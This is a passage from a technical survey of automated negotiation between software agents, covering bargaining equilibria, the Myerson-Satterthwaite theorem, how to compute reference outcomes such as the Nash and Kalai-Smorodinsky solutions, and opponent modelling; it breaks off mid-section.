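The probability density of a gap $x$ between value and cost is $1 - x$, so the expected gains with full information and in this equilibrium are

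$$\int_0^1 x(1-x)\,dx = \frac16 \qquad \text{and} \qquad \int_{1/4}^1 x(1-x)\,dx = \frac{9}{64}.$$

The equilibrium therefore yields 84.4% of the full-information total. A trade would benefit both traders in half of all cases, but they trade in only 9/32 of cases, so they complete 56% of the beneficial deals. The share of value is higher than the share of deals because every missed deal was worth less than 1/4. A tester who counts agreements would judge the same pair quite differently from one who adds up utilities.

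This equilibrium is one of many. In another, the buyer bids 1/2 if its value is at least 1/2 and 0 otherwise, while the seller asks 1/2 if its cost is at most 1/2 and 1 otherwise. The expected gain is then 1/8, or 75% of the full-information total. In a third, the buyer always bids 0 and the seller always asks 1, so they never trade, and neither can gain by changing strategy alone. *Equilibria of the sealed-bid mechanism for bargaining with incomplete information* (1989) describes two infinite families of such equilibria, some as efficient as private information allows and others with no gains.

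People seem to settle near the linear equilibrium. *The Sealed Bid Mechanism* reports eight experiments in which participants captured a large part of the available gains and behaved broadly as that equilibrium predicts. In *Strategic Play and Adaptive Learning in the Sealed-Bid Bargaining Mechanism* (1998), buyers and sellers played 50 rounds each, and their bids and asks agreed well with Chatterjee and Samuelson's solution. These results give some support for using 84.4% as a prediction, at least for this protocol.

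### The Myerson-Satterthwaite theorem

A better protocol might be expected to recover the missing 15.6%, perhaps by letting the traders exchange more offers. Myerson and Satterthwaite (1983), in *Efficient Mechanisms for Bilateral Trading*, proved that none can. Their theorem applies under these conditions:

- One seller and one buyer negotiate over a single indivisible object.
- Each knows its own valuation and not the other's. The valuations are independent, and every value within each trader's range is possible.
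- The two ranges overlap, so the traders cannot be sure in advance whether a deal is worthwhile.
- Both are risk-neutral, meaning that they care only about their average gain in money.
- Taking part is voluntary, so every type must expect at least as much from the protocol as from staying out.
- No outsider adds money.

Under these conditions, no protocol has an equilibrium in which the traders make a deal exactly when the buyer's value exceeds the seller's cost.

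The theorem covers every protocol at once because of the revelation principle. For any equilibrium of any protocol, however many turns it has, a neutral computer could ask each trader for its type, play that type's equilibrium strategy on its behalf, and announce the result. Neither trader would gain by lying to the computer, because lying would amount to playing another type's strategy, which was available in the original protocol and no better there. So it is enough to study protocols in which both traders report their types truthfully.

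A protocol must leave negotiators enough gain to make truthful reporting worthwhile. If a buyer with value $v$ reports a slightly lower value, $v - \varepsilon$, it trades as often and on the same terms as a buyer whose value is $v - \varepsilon$, but each trade is worth $\varepsilon$ more to it. To keep it honest, the protocol must give it at least the lower-value buyer's expected gain plus $\varepsilon$ times that buyer's probability of trading. Adding up these steps from the lowest possible value gives the minimum expected gain for a buyer of each value.

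If the buyer's value and the seller's cost are independent and uniform on $[0,1]$, and every worthwhile trade goes through, a buyer with value $x$ trades with probability $x$. A buyer with value $v$ must therefore have an expected gain of at least $\int_0^v x\,dx = v^2/2$, which averages 1/6 over all buyers. Likewise, a seller with cost $c$ must have an expected gain of at least $(1-c)^2/2$, which also averages 1/6. The two sides together need 1/3, but the trades create only 1/6, so full efficiency would require a subsidy as large as the entire expected gain from trade.

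A protocol can balance its budget by giving up the least valuable trades, which also reduces the amount it must pay traders to report honestly. If the traders make a deal only when $v$ exceeds $c$ by at least $t$, the two sides must receive a total of $(1-t)^3/3$ to report honestly, and the trades create gains of $1/6 - t^2/2 + t^3/3$. The smallest $t$ at which the gains cover the required payments is 1/4, where both amounts equal 9/64. The linear equilibrium of the sealed-bid auction has the same threshold, so it loses only the gains that private information forces it to lose. Myerson and Satterthwaite showed that no other trading rule does better in the uniform case.

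Therefore, no pair of self-interested agents in equilibrium can reach the full-information total in this setting. A tester who scored agents against 1/6 would give 84.4% to a pair whose combined result no protocol could improve. The highest surplus compatible with honest reporting and voluntary participation can be calculated, according to lecture notes from Ohio State University, and that figure, 9/64, would be a fairer standard for such a pair. The bound applies only to self-interested agents. Two programs designed to bid honestly would obtain the full 1/6 together, but a program that shades its bids could exploit them.

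The theorem also helps check claims that look too good. *Ransomware Negotiation* (Zhang, Shen and colleagues, 2025) proposes a protocol for an attacker and a victim with private reservation values, and assumes that both values come from one uniform distribution known to both parties. The protocol settles whenever the victim's value exceeds the attacker's, needs no subsidy, and, according to the paper's proof, makes honest reports optimal for both. The theorem implies that some condition must fail. The attacker's average payoff from a settlement is half the victim's reported value, minus the attacker's own reservation value. An attacker whose reservation value is more than half the victim's therefore loses on average by settling and would do better to overstate that value, so the proof of honesty does not hold.

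#### Where the theorem does not apply

Full efficiency is easy if the ranges of the buyer's possible values and the seller's possible costs do not overlap. For example, if the buyer's value is always above 0.6 and the seller's cost is always below 0.4, they can trade at 0.5 every time. Garratt and Pycia show in *Efficient Bilateral Trade* that two privately informed parties can also trade efficiently if they are sufficiently risk-averse, or if their wealth affects how much they value the object strongly enough.

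Most negotiating programs also deal with several issues at once. *Efficient Mechanisms for Multi‐Asset Bilateral Trading* (Figueroa and Skreta, 2026) studies two agents negotiating over two assets. It describes this as a minimal departure from the classic model, yet an agent's type already takes three numbers to describe. The 84.4% figure may not hold in a domain with ten issues and private weights on each.

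The theorem still applies when bargaining can continue for extra turns, but traders then often reach a deal late instead of missing it, and the delay reveals information. Gerding and colleagues give the example of a union that does not know how much its workers are worth to a firm. A firm that gains little from the workers can show this by enduring a strike, because a firm that gains a lot would lose more money by doing so. Simply telling the union would not persuade it, since both kinds of firm would say the same thing. Cramton (1984), in *Bargaining with Incomplete Information*, derives an equilibrium in which delay reveals information gradually, and faster when delay costs more.

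### Computing equilibria for negotiating agents

In the sealed-bid auction, each side moves once. Under alternating offers, an agent's beliefs change with every offer and refusal, so theorists look for a sequential equilibrium, a set of strategies and beliefs that meets two conditions. Each strategy has to be the best available at every point in the talks, given the beliefs, and the beliefs have to follow from the strategies by Bayes' rule, the standard formula for revising probabilities from evidence. These conditions are circular, because what an agent infers from a refusal depends on which types would refuse, and that depends in turn on what the agent would infer. Working backwards from the deadline is no longer enough, because beliefs on the last turn depend on all the earlier moves.

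Fatima and colleagues avoided part of this difficulty in their 2001 model by restricting the strategies. The probabilities each agent assigns to its opponent's possible reservation prices and deadlines are private, but it is common knowledge that both agents use time-dependent strategies, which move from an opening price to a final price as time passes. A "Boulware" agent hardly moves until time has almost run out, while a "Conceder" moves quickly to its final price.

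An agent then only has to choose its final price and when to reach it. Suppose the buyer gains from a late agreement and the seller has one of two possible deadlines, both earlier than the buyer's. The buyer can concede enough by the earlier deadline to be sure of a deal, or hold out until the later one and lose the deal if the seller leaves at the earlier one. In one of their numerical experiments, holding out was better when the probability of the earlier deadline was below about 0.3.

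When both agents choose this way, the one with the longer deadline gets the whole gap between the two reservation prices. Tuomas Sandholm and Nir Vulkan had found the same division in a model with common knowledge of the deadline probabilities. In their model, both agents wait until the first deadline, when one of them concedes everything. Impatience has no effect on their result, but it affects payoffs in the 2001 model.

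In 2004, Fatima and colleagues extended the analysis to several issues settled one at a time, and proved that the agents' best strategies form a sequential equilibrium even though each agent's beliefs are private. This partly answers Wilson's objection. The model still assumes that both agents use time-dependent tactics, though a rival firm's agent may not.

*Automated Negotiation for Complex Multi-Agent Resource Allocation* (An, 2010), a doctoral thesis at the University of Massachusetts, drops that restriction and goes back to a common prior. A buyer and a seller bargain over a price, with known deadlines and discount factors. Only the buyer's reservation price is private, and the seller knows its possible values and their probabilities. An's algorithm searches forwards through the beliefs the seller could come to hold, solves the rest of the game for each, and works backwards, checking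 at every step that no type of buyer would gain by imitating another. It can ignore most beliefs because An proves that if some types of buyer accept an offer and others refuse it, those that accept have the higher reservation prices.

In one of An's examples, the seller's reservation price is 10 and the buyer's is 100, 60 or 50, with probabilities of 1/4, 1/2 and 1/4. The seller opens with 49.2. A buyer with a reservation price of 100 or 60 accepts, while a buyer with a reservation price of 50 refuses and offers 42. The refusal reveals the buyer's reservation price, so the seller accepts. A buyer with a reservation price of 100 could also refuse and pay 42, but the delay would cut its payoff from 30.48 to 20.88.

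An shows that an earlier backward-induction algorithm by Fatima and co-workers, designed for several issues with uncertain weights, omits this check on imitation and fails when applied to this problem. In the test case, the seller's reservation price is 10, and the buyer's is 90 with probability 0.8 and 70 with probability 0.2. The algorithm has the seller open at 52.79, which a 90 buyer should accept and a 70 buyer should refuse. A refusal therefore persuades the seller that it faces a 70 buyer, from whom it would accept 41.92. The 90 buyer gets 30.77 by refusing and offering that price, against 29.77 by accepting, so the proposed strategies are not an equilibrium. The algorithm calculated what the buyer would accept from the seller's original beliefs and ignored how a refusal would change them.

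An's best-known figure is that 99.7% of the games had at least one equilibrium in pure strategies, which involve no randomising. The games were random draws from a particular family:

| Feature | Range in An's test games |
|---|---|
| Deadline | 2 to 14 turns |
| Possible reservation prices of the buyer | 2 to 9 |
| Buyer's reservation price | 40 to 100 |
| Seller's reservation price | 5 to 20 |
| Discount factors | 0.5 to 1 |

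The buyer's lowest possible reservation price was always above the seller's, so both sides knew that a deal was possible. The games therefore lacked the uncertainty about whether a deal exists that drives the Myerson-Satterthwaite theorem. Almost all the games without an equilibrium had the shortest deadline, two turns. At that deadline, 95% to 98% of games had an equilibrium, depending on the number of buyer types. At every longer deadline, at least 99.8% did.

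The existence of an equilibrium also falls well short of a prediction, because a game can have many. The average number of equilibria per game rose from 1.64, with two turns and two buyer types, to 155, with fourteen turns and nine types. These counts are probably too high. For the three-buyer example, An lists a second equilibrium in which the 60 buyer also refuses 49.2. That buyer is indifferent at 49.2, so the seller could ask slightly less, win its acceptance and raise its own expected payoff from 23.2 to nearly 28.6. The second equilibrium therefore fails. If the program accepts other ties of this kind, the 99.7% may be slightly high as well.

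Running time also limits the algorithm. On an ordinary computer of the period, it took 0.01 seconds for the smallest games and almost three minutes for the largest. The largest games had fourteen turns, one issue and one unknown number, but were still far smaller than the sessions in agent competitions.

An also compared the equilibrium strategies with time-dependent ones in more than a million random games. Against an opponent playing its equilibrium strategy, an agent did much better with its own equilibrium strategy than with a time-dependent strategy at any of three concession rates. That ranking follows from the definition of equilibrium, so the simulations add only the size of the gap. The agents' combined utility was also highest when both played equilibrium strategies, which does not follow from the definition.

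### Equilibrium agents against people

In the fishing dispute, where both sides had full information, the equilibrium agent often failed to reach agreements with people until its designers added heuristics. *Human-Agent Decision-making* (Kraus, 2016) reviews later attempts, including two with private preferences.

One study used a job interview and a negotiation between England and Zimbabwe over a tobacco treaty. Each side knew that the other had one of a few possible utility functions. Kraus and her co-workers computed the Bayesian Nash equilibrium and compared the resulting agent's offers with the deals that pairs of people reached. The offers would have given the other side far less, so the researchers concluded that people would have refused them. This is a reasonable forecast given the failure in the fishing dispute, but they never tested it by running the agent against people.

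In the other attempt, equilibrium agents did negotiate with people. In a "revelation game", two players first choose whether to disclose their private information truthfully and then negotiate for two rounds. Kraus had some hope for equilibrium play here, because behavioural economists had found that people often follow it when deciding whether to reveal private information. Her group computed one equilibrium in which both players reveal their types and another in which neither does.

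People scored higher than the equilibrium agents, which negotiated badly, and negotiation affected scores more than disclosure did. In the last round, the agents made very selfish offers, the best strategy in theory against an opponent who would accept anything better than nothing, and people rejected most of them. In the first round, the agents made generous offers that people usually accepted, but the agents gained little from them. An agent called SIGAL, which used machine learning to predict how people make offers, respond to them and disclose information, outscored both the people and the equilibrium agents.

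Later negotiating agents made more use of types than of equilibrium strategies. For the job and tobacco negotiations, Kraus's group built QOAgent, which uses Bayes' rule to judge which of the possible utility functions best fits its opponent, then looks for offers that are good for itself and reasonable for the other side. It scored significantly higher than people in one role of each negotiation. Its successor, KBAgent, also used records of earlier sessions to estimate which offers people would accept, and did better than people in both roles. Equilibrium agents have had some success as well. Kraus lists one that did significantly better than people in one role of a three-player contract game.

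The contrast with the sealed-bid experiments may arise partly because at least some of those participants had 50 rounds in which to adjust their bids. It may also arise partly because a person can turn down a last offer for being selfish, whereas a sealed bid that falls short simply produces no trade.

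## How to compute a full-information reference outcome

To score real agents, a tester needs a reference outcome for each negotiation. When preferences are private, equilibria take too long to compute for sessions with thousands of offers, so De Jonge replaces the real negotiation with a simpler game and solves that.

### Three obstacles and a simpler game

According to de Jonge, three features of real-time negotiation make the exact game intractable. First, the agents do not know each other's utility functions. Second, they cannot observe how long their messages take to arrive, so their information about what has happened is slightly imperfect even though both see every offer. For example, a buyer that sends an offer 59.9 seconds into a 60-second session does not know when the seller received it or how long the seller had to answer. Third, future delays are random, so neither agent can tell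 how many turns remain, and there is no definite last turn from which to reason backwards.

To solve this game exactly, an analyst would have to specify what each agent believes about the other's preferences and about the delays so far. The analyst would then have to average over all possible future delays to evaluate each choice, and repeat the calculation on each of thousands of turns.

De Jonge instead assumes that both agents know both utility functions and both reservation values, ignores the delays, and looks for ordinary Nash equilibria. An analyst then needs no theory of beliefs and does not have to identify a last turn.

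The agents are not playing this simpler game, so using its results as a reference needs some justification. De Jonge argues that the results are an upper bound, because agents without the information cannot expect to do better than agents with it. This holds for one agent facing an opponent with a fixed strategy, since an informed agent can always ignore what it knows. The argument is weaker when the opponent is also informed and changes its play.

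### Every efficient deal is an equilibrium result

De Jonge proves that, given enough time, every offer that is Pareto-optimal and individually rational is the result of some Nash equilibrium. In the proof, each side concedes as far as its target and no further.

Let $\omega^*$ be the target offer, $u_b$ and $u_s$ the utilities of the buyer and the seller, and $r_b$ and $r_s$ their reservation values. Each agent first proposes the offer it likes best, then works down its own ranking towards $\omega^*$. It never proposes or accepts anything worth less to it than $\omega^*$. When one agent proposes $\omega^*$, the other accepts.

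Suppose the buyer tries some other strategy. The seller still refuses every offer worth less to it than the target, so any deal the buyer can get satisfies $u_s(\omega) \ge u_s(\omega^*)$. If that deal also gave the buyer more than $u_b(\omega^*)$, then $\omega^*$ would not be Pareto-optimal, so no deal the buyer can get is better for it than the target. Ending without a deal would give the buyer only $r_b$, which is less than $u_b(\omega^*)$ because the target is individually rational. The same reasoning applies to the seller, so the two strategies form an equilibrium.

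If the target in the price and delivery example is low-normal, the buyer proposes low-fast, then low-normal, and stops there. The seller starts with high-slow and would need six offers to reach low-normal, but it accepts low-normal as soon as the buyer proposes it, because its rule is to accept anything worth at least 0.35 to it. The buyer would prefer low-fast, but the seller refuses it, and the buyer refuses the several offers the seller would prefer because they are worth less than 0.85 to the buyer. The time condition matters because an agent that concedes one offer at a time through a list of millions could run out of time before it reaches its target.

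Low-normal, low-slow and middle-slow all satisfy the theorem, so the buyer could get 0.85, 0.7 or 0.35 in equilibrium, and full information alone doesn't determine which.

The theorem also allows bad equilibria. If both agents propose and accept only middle-normal, neither can gain by changing alone, because the other would refuse low-slow even though both prefer it. If both refuse every offer, neither can gain by changing alone either, and they never reach a deal. A tester who restricts the reference to Pareto-optimal offers therefore adds a requirement beyond Nash equilibrium. The requirement is reasonable, because two agents that could both see the whole table would have no reason to settle on middle-normal.

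### Threats near the deadline

The equilibria in the proof rely on threats that an agent would be worse off carrying out, like the seller's in the ultimatum game. If the target is low-slow and the buyer proposes low-normal on the last turn, the seller's strategy is to refuse, although the seller would gain by accepting.

If the agents know which of them will make the last offer, their threats are no longer credible. A buyer with the last offer can propose low-normal and expect the seller to accept, so the buyer has no reason to accept less than 0.85 earlier, unless delay lowers payoffs. If the seller has the last offer, it can expect to get middle-slow in the same way. Both outcomes are subgame-perfect, and which one applies depends only on who makes the last offer.

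In real-time sessions this advantage is less certain, because message delays can decide who makes the last offer. Suppose both agents know that each has an equal chance of making it. By waiting, each expects the average of 0.85 and 0.35, which is 0.6. Low-slow gives both of them 0.7, and no other offer gives both at least 0.6, so they should agree on low-slow before the deadline. They should also do so whenever the buyer's chance of making the last offer is between 0.3 and 0.7. If that chance is above 0.7, the buyer does better to wait.

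A late offer may also fail to arrive. A buyer that is sure it will make the last offer can settle for low-slow now or wait and propose low-normal at the last moment. This is the same gamble as proposing low-normal to a seller whose reservation value is uncertain, so waiting is better only if the chance that the late offer arrives in time for the seller to answer is above 8/11.

The rules of the protocol can remove the uncertainty. Suppose the agents may propose only the four individually rational offers and may not repeat an offer that either has already made. The talks then last at most four turns, however much time remains. When two offers remain, the responder can refuse the one on the table and propose the other, which its opponent will accept because it is better than no deal. The responder therefore gets whichever offer it prefers. Working backwards from there gives low-slow as the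 outcome, whichever agent starts. If the buyer opens with low-normal, for example, the seller refuses and proposes low-slow. The buyer accepts, because a refusal would leave only middle-normal and middle-slow, and the seller would then get middle-slow.

A program's threat to refuse a small gain may be more credible than a person's, because an agent coded to reject every offer worth less than 0.7 will do so even on the last turn. But the threat helps the agent only if its opponent knows about the code, and under the usual protocols the opponent sees only offers. If the opponent doesn't know, the two agents may fail to reach a deal.

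### Four ways to pick one offer

A tester has to add a rule that selects one offer as the reference outcome. Let $A$ be the set of individually rational offers, those with $u_b(\omega) > r_b$ and $u_s(\omega) > r_s$. If $A$ is empty, the reference is no deal. Otherwise, four rules are common.

The Nash solution is the offer in $A$ with the largest product of gains over no deal:

$$\max_{\omega \in A}\; (u_b(\omega) - r_b)(u_s(\omega) - r_s)$$

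The Kalai-Smorodinsky solution compares each agent's gain with the largest gain it could hope for. Let $m_b$ and $m_s$ be the highest utilities that the buyer and the seller can get from any offer in $A$. For a finite list of offers, the rule is to make the smaller of the two proportions as large as possible:

$$\max_{\omega \in A}\; \min\left(\frac{u_b(\omega) - r_b}{m_b - r_b},\; \frac{u_s(\omega) - r_s}{m_s - r_s}\right)$$

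The max-sum solution is the offer with the highest total utility, $u_b(\omega) + u_s(\omega)$. The one-sided best offer for the buyer is the offer in $A$ with the highest $u_b(\omega)$, which is the buyer's best deal that the seller would accept over no deal.

In the example, both reservation values are 0.3, and both $m_b$ and $m_s$ are 0.85.

| Offer | Product of gains (Nash) | Smaller proportion (Kalai-Smorodinsky) | Sum of utilities | Buyer's utility |
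|---|---|---|---|---|
| low-normal | 0.0275 | 0.09 | 1.2 | 0.85 |
| low-slow | 0.16 | 0.73 | 1.4 | 0.7 |
| middle-normal | 0.04 | 0.36 | 1.0 | 0.5 |
| middle-slow | 0.0275 | 0.09 | 1.2 | 0.35 |

The Nash, Kalai-Smorodinsky and max-sum solutions are all low-slow, which gives each agent 0.7. The buyer's one-sided best offer is low-normal, which gives it 0.85, and the seller's is middle-slow. The three solutions agree here because the two sides' preferences mirror each other, which is unusual outside textbook examples.

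#### The Nash solution

Nash's rule follows from four conditions. The chosen deal must be Pareto-optimal. Both agents must gain equally if the problem looks the same from both sides. The choice must not depend on the scale or zero point of either agent's utility function. Finally, the choice must stay the same if some unchosen deals become unavailable (independence of irrelevant alternatives).

The proof shows where the product comes from. Each agent's utility can be rescaled so that the deal with the largest product of gains gives each agent a gain of 1. Nash assumed that the set of possible deals is convex, which means that any point on a straight line between two possible deals is also possible. No deal can then have gains that add up to more than 2. If one did, points near (1, 1) on the line to that deal would have a product greater than 1, so (1, 1) would not be the maximum.

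So every deal lies in the triangle where both gains are at least 0 and add up to at most 2. The triangle is symmetric between the two sides, so by the first two conditions the choice from it must be (1, 1). Removing the points that were not available doesn't change which deal is chosen, by the fourth condition, and neither does undoing the rescaling, by the third.

Nash's solution suits a tester who wants a fairness standard that doesn't depend on how the utilities are scaled. *MiCRO for Multilateral Negotiations* lists the Nash and Kalai-Smorodinsky solutions as the usual ways to measure an outcome's fairness.

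Testers also use Nash's solution as a prediction, which needs more care. *Do LLM Agents Negotiate Rationally?* (2026), which studies negotiating agents built on language models, bases an efficiency benchmark on Nash's and Rubinstein's results and treats them as essentially the same solution. They coincide only if the two agents are equally patient and delay barely reduces the value of a deal. When agents with discount factors of 0.9 and 0.8 split a sum of 1, the more patient one gets 0.714 in Rubinstein's model if it proposes first, while Nash's solution gives it 0.5. As turns get shorter, its share in Rubinstein's model approaches 0.679, so the difference remains.

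#### The Kalai-Smorodinsky solution

Kalai and Smorodinsky (1975), in *Other Solutions to Nash's Bargaining Problem*, also proved that four conditions lead to a unique solution, but they replaced Nash's independence condition with monotonicity. If the set of possible deals grows so that the seller's highest possible utility is at least as great as before for every utility the buyer could have, and the buyer's range of utilities stays the same, monotonicity requires that the seller not end up worse off.

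Under Nash's rule, an agent's utility can fall when its possibilities improve. Suppose that both reservation values are 0 and the agents can reach any point in the region with corners (0, 0), (1, 0), (0, 1) and (0.75, 0.75), with the buyer's utility first. The Nash solution is (0.75, 0.75). Now suppose the last corner moves to (1, 0.7). For any utility the buyer could have, the seller can get at least as much as before and usually more. The upper edge of the new region is the line $u_s = 1 - 0.3u_b$, so the product of the utilities is $u_b(1 - 0.3u_b)$, which rises until $u_b$ reaches 1. The Nash solution therefore moves to (1, 0.7), and the seller's utility falls from 0.75 to 0.7.

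Each agent's highest possible utility is 1, so the Kalai-Smorodinsky solution gives both the same utility. Setting $u_b = 1 - 0.3u_b$ gives $u_b = 1/1.3$, so the solution is about (0.77, 0.77). The seller gains from the larger region, as monotonicity requires.

Nash's solution can also be defended. Moving from (0.77, 0.77) to (1, 0.7) raises the buyer's gain by 30% and lowers the seller's by 9%, so a seller who insisted on equality would leave a lot of value unused. A tester has to choose between these views of fairness, because no rule can satisfy both independence and monotonicity along with the other three conditions.

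The choice of rule changes the scores. In the larger region, a seller that gets 0.7 scores 100% against the Nash reference and 91% against the Kalai-Smorodinsky reference, while a buyer that gets 0.77 scores 77% against Nash and 100% against Kalai-Smorodinsky. A report that compares agents with "the fair outcome" should therefore name the rule that defines it.

#### The max-sum solution

Total utility is the natural measure to maximise when one organisation owns both agents, as in the ADEPT system for departments of British Telecom. It also suits experiments in which each agent plays both roles. If two copies of the same agent design agree on (1, 0.7) in the larger region and then swap roles, the design averages 0.85, compared with 0.77 under the Kalai-Smorodinsky deal.

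Adding utilities assumes that one unit means the same to both agents. Multiplying all the seller's utilities by 3, including its reservation value, would make the total 0.7 + 2.1 = 2.8 for low-slow and 0.35 + 2.55 = 2.9 for middle-slow. The max-sum solution would move to middle-slow, although neither agent's preferences had changed. The Nash and Kalai-Smorodinsky solutions would stay at low-slow. Using a scale from 0 to 1 hides this problem but does not solve it, because an agent with little at stake in the negotiation gets the same scale as one with a lot at stake.

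#### The one-sided best offer

The one-sided best offer always gives one agent the most it could get, provided the opponent accepts only deals it prefers to no deal. It is that agent's best equilibrium result in de Jonge's theorem, and also the subgame-perfect result when that agent is known to have the last offer and delay does not reduce utility. The other three rules treat the agents alike, so they give one agent the most it could get only when the available deals favour it. For example, the Nash solution at (1, 0.7) gives the buyer its maximum.

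A buyer measured against the Nash solution can score above 100%. If it obtains low-normal, for example, it gets 0.85 against a reference of 0.7. Measured against its one-sided best, the same buyer scores exactly 100%. But two competent agents can't both reach their one-sided best. If the buyer gets 0.85, the seller gets 0.35, which is 41% of the seller's own one-sided best.

One reason not to treat the one-sided best offer as a forecast is that Kraus's equilibrium agents made very selfish last offers of this type to people, who rejected most of them.

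### What knowing the reservation value is worth

The one-sided best offer depends on both the opponent's utility function and its reservation value, and a tester may give an agent only one of the two. Suppose the buyer knows the seller's column of the table but not the seller's reservation value, which is equally likely to be 0.3 or 0.4. The buyer makes one final offer, and the seller accepts any offer worth more to it than no deal.

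If the buyer knows the reservation value, it proposes low-normal to a seller at 0.3 and gets 0.85. To a seller at 0.4 it proposes low-slow and gets 0.7. On average it gets

$$0.5 \times 0.85 + 0.5 \times 0.7 = 0.775.$$

If the buyer doesn't know the seller's reservation value, it must make the same offer to both types of seller. Low-normal gives it an expected utility of $0.5 \times 0.85 + 0.5 \times 0.3 = 0.575$, because the seller with a reservation value of 0.4 refuses. Low-slow gives it 0.7 for certain, so it proposes low-slow. Knowing the reservation value therefore raises its expected utility from 0.7 to 0.775, a gain of 0.075.

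The figure depends on the probabilities. If the seller's value is 0.3 with probability $p$, the informed buyer gets $0.7 + 0.15p$, while the uninformed buyer gets the greater of 0.7 and $0.3 + 0.55p$. The difference is $0.15p$ when $p$ is below 8/11 and $0.4(1-p)$ when it is above. It is largest, at about 0.11, when $p = 8/11$ and the uninformed buyer is indifferent between its two offers.

The value also depends on which offers are available. If the seller's reservation value were either 0.3 or 0.34, knowing which would be worth nothing, because the seller would accept low-normal either way. Information about a reservation value matters only when an available offer lies between the possible values, which may not happen with a short list of offers.

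Extra turns help the buyer less when the seller thinks ahead. Suppose the buyer can make two offers and delay lowers neither side's payoff. It could propose low-normal first and fall back on low-slow if the seller refuses. This earns the full 0.775 against a seller that immediately accepts anything above its reservation value. A seller that thinks ahead will refuse low-normal even if its reservation value is 0.3, because low-slow will follow. The refusal cannot make the buyer think 0.3 is more likely than before, so the buyer does propose low-slow and gets 0.7 again.

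An agent that falls short of the full-information reference has therefore not necessarily made a mistake. In this example, a buyer that proposes low-slow scores 82% of its one-sided best offer against sellers at 0.3, but without the information, no other bidding strategy would raise its average.

### Finding the reference in large domains

A program can check every offer when there are nine, or when there are almost ten million, as with ten issues of five options each. Twenty such issues allow about 95 trillion offers, so a program needs a shortcut.

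When utilities are additive, the tester can find the max-sum solution by picking the best option on each issue separately, because the combined utility is the sum of the totals for each issue. In the example, the two agents' weighted scores add up to 0.7, 0.5 and 0.3 for a low, middle and high price, and to 0.3, 0.5 and 0.7 for fast, normal and slow delivery. This takes six calculations and gives a low price with slow delivery. The tester still has to confirm that both agents prefer this outcome to no deal, because the shortcut ignores reservation values.

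A product of utilities can't be maximized separately on each issue, but the program can build the list of Pareto-optimal offers one issue at a time. It starts with the options on the first issue, combines each with every option on the second, and drops a combination if another is better for one agent and at least as good for the other. This is safe because the dropped combination would still be worse if both were completed with the same options on the remaining issues. After the last issue, the program discards offers that fall below either agent's reservation value and applies the tester's chosen rule to the rest.

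The list can still grow long. One remedy is to divide the buyer's utility into steps of 0.001 and keep only the combination with the highest utility for the seller in each step, which limits the list to about a thousand entries. This can reduce the buyer's utility by at most 0.001 per issue, so the error over twenty issues is at most 0.02.

### Errors that change the reference

#### Leaving out the reservation values

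Some calculations multiply or add the raw utilities, which amounts to assuming that both agents get 0 without a deal. Suppose two agents split a sum of 1, and the seller can get 0.4 elsewhere while the buyer can get nothing. Nash's rule gives the buyer 0.3 and the seller 0.7, so that each gains 0.3 over no deal. Maximizing the product of the raw shares instead gives each agent 0.5. A seller that obtained 0.6 would then appear to have beaten the reference by 20%, when it had reached only 86% of the correct reference of 0.7.

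Maximizing the product of raw utilities can even produce a reference deal that one side would refuse. If the buyer in the price and delivery example had another supplier worth 0.75 to it, low-normal would be the only individually rational offer. Low-slow would still have the largest product of raw utilities, but it gives the buyer only 0.7, less than the other supplier would.

A program that subtracts the reservation values but doesn't discard the unacceptable offers can choose a deal that both agents would reject. Suppose both reservation values are 0.8, so that no offer suits both agents and the right reference is no deal. For high-fast, both gains are 0.3 − 0.8 = −0.5, and their product is positive, 0.25. Maximizing the product would then select high-fast, which gives each agent 0.5 less than it would get by walking away.

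#### Treating a short list as a convex region

The proofs by Nash and by Kalai and Smorodinsky assume a convex set of deals. Economists usually justify this by letting the parties agree to a lottery. If two agents toss a coin between low-normal and middle-slow, each expects 0.6, the average of 0.85 and 0.35. Under the alternating offers protocol, an agent normally cannot propose a lottery, so the agents can choose only from the listed deals.

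Suppose the seller cannot combine a low price with slow delivery, so low-slow is removed from the table. A tester who treats points on the lines between the remaining offers as possible deals will find a Nash solution at (0.6, 0.6), halfway between low-normal and middle-slow, but no offer gives those utilities. Among the real offers, middle-normal has the largest product of utilities and gives each agent 0.5. Two agents that agreed on it would score 83% against the tester's reference, even though they had found the best available compromise.

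The same mistake can make rules disagree. The Nash and Kalai-Smorodinsky solutions differ in the region with corners (0, 0), (1, 0), (0, 1) and (1, 0.7). But if those corners are the only offers and both reservation values are 0, both rules select (1, 0.7), because it is the only offer that gives both agents more than no deal.

A finite list can also produce ties. If both low-slow and middle-normal were unavailable, low-normal and middle-slow would have the same product of gains, and a program's choice between them might depend on the order of its list. A tester should report both offers, or choose a way to break ties before running any agents. Under the Kalai-Smorodinsky rule, two offers may have the same smaller proportion while one of them is better for the other agent. The tester should then take the better one, or the reference will not be Pareto-optimal.

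The uniqueness proof for Nash's rule does not carry over unchanged to finite lists of deals. It scales the gains so that the deal with the largest product gives each side 1, then uses convexity to show that no deal's gains add up to more than 2. A finite list can include both that deal and one with gains of 1.9 and 0.5, whose product is only 0.95 but whose gains add up to 2.4. A tester can still choose the deal with the largest product, but has to justify the rule by conditions meant for finite sets. Mariotti (2005), in *Nash bargaining theory when the number of alternatives can be finite*, extends Nash's theory to such cases, and *Bargaining over a finite set of alternatives* (2011) also treats the finite problem.

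## How an agent estimates its opponent

Unlike a tester, a buyer in the talks cannot read the seller's column of the table and must infer it from the seller's offers. Opponent models mainly estimate the opponent's preferences, its reservation value, how it bids, and which offers it would accept. Some also estimate its deadline, usually together with the reservation value.

No offer shows any of these directly. When the seller proposes middle-slow, the buyer learns only that the seller is willing to propose it at that moment. Refusals are also ambiguous. Nguyen, Seo and Wang (2026) point out in *Scalable Opponent Strategy Estimation in Imperfect-Information Games* that an agent may reject an offer because of its private valuation or its negotiation strategy. To infer the seller's utilities, the buyer has to assume something about how the seller bids, but to infer how the seller bids, it needs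 the seller's utilities. Every estimation method relies on an assumption to get around this circularity.

| What the agent estimates | Evidence in the talks | Assumption that links the two |
|---|---|---|
| Preferences | Which options the opponent offers, and in what order | It starts with its favourite offers and concedes gradually |
| Reservation value | How far its offers fall, and when they stop falling | It concedes along a curve of known shape that ends at its reservation value |
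| Bidding behaviour | The value of its offers over time | Its later offers continue the earlier pattern |
| Acceptance behaviour | The offers it has made and refused | It would accept any offer that it would make itself |

### Weighing candidate utility functions

Bayesian learning starts with a list of utility functions that the opponent might have and shifts probability towards those that fit its offers. Hindriks and Tykhonov, in *Opponent Modelling in Automated Multi-Issue Negotiation Using Bayesian Learning*, published a version for several issues in 2008. They assume additive utilities, and their agent works as follows:

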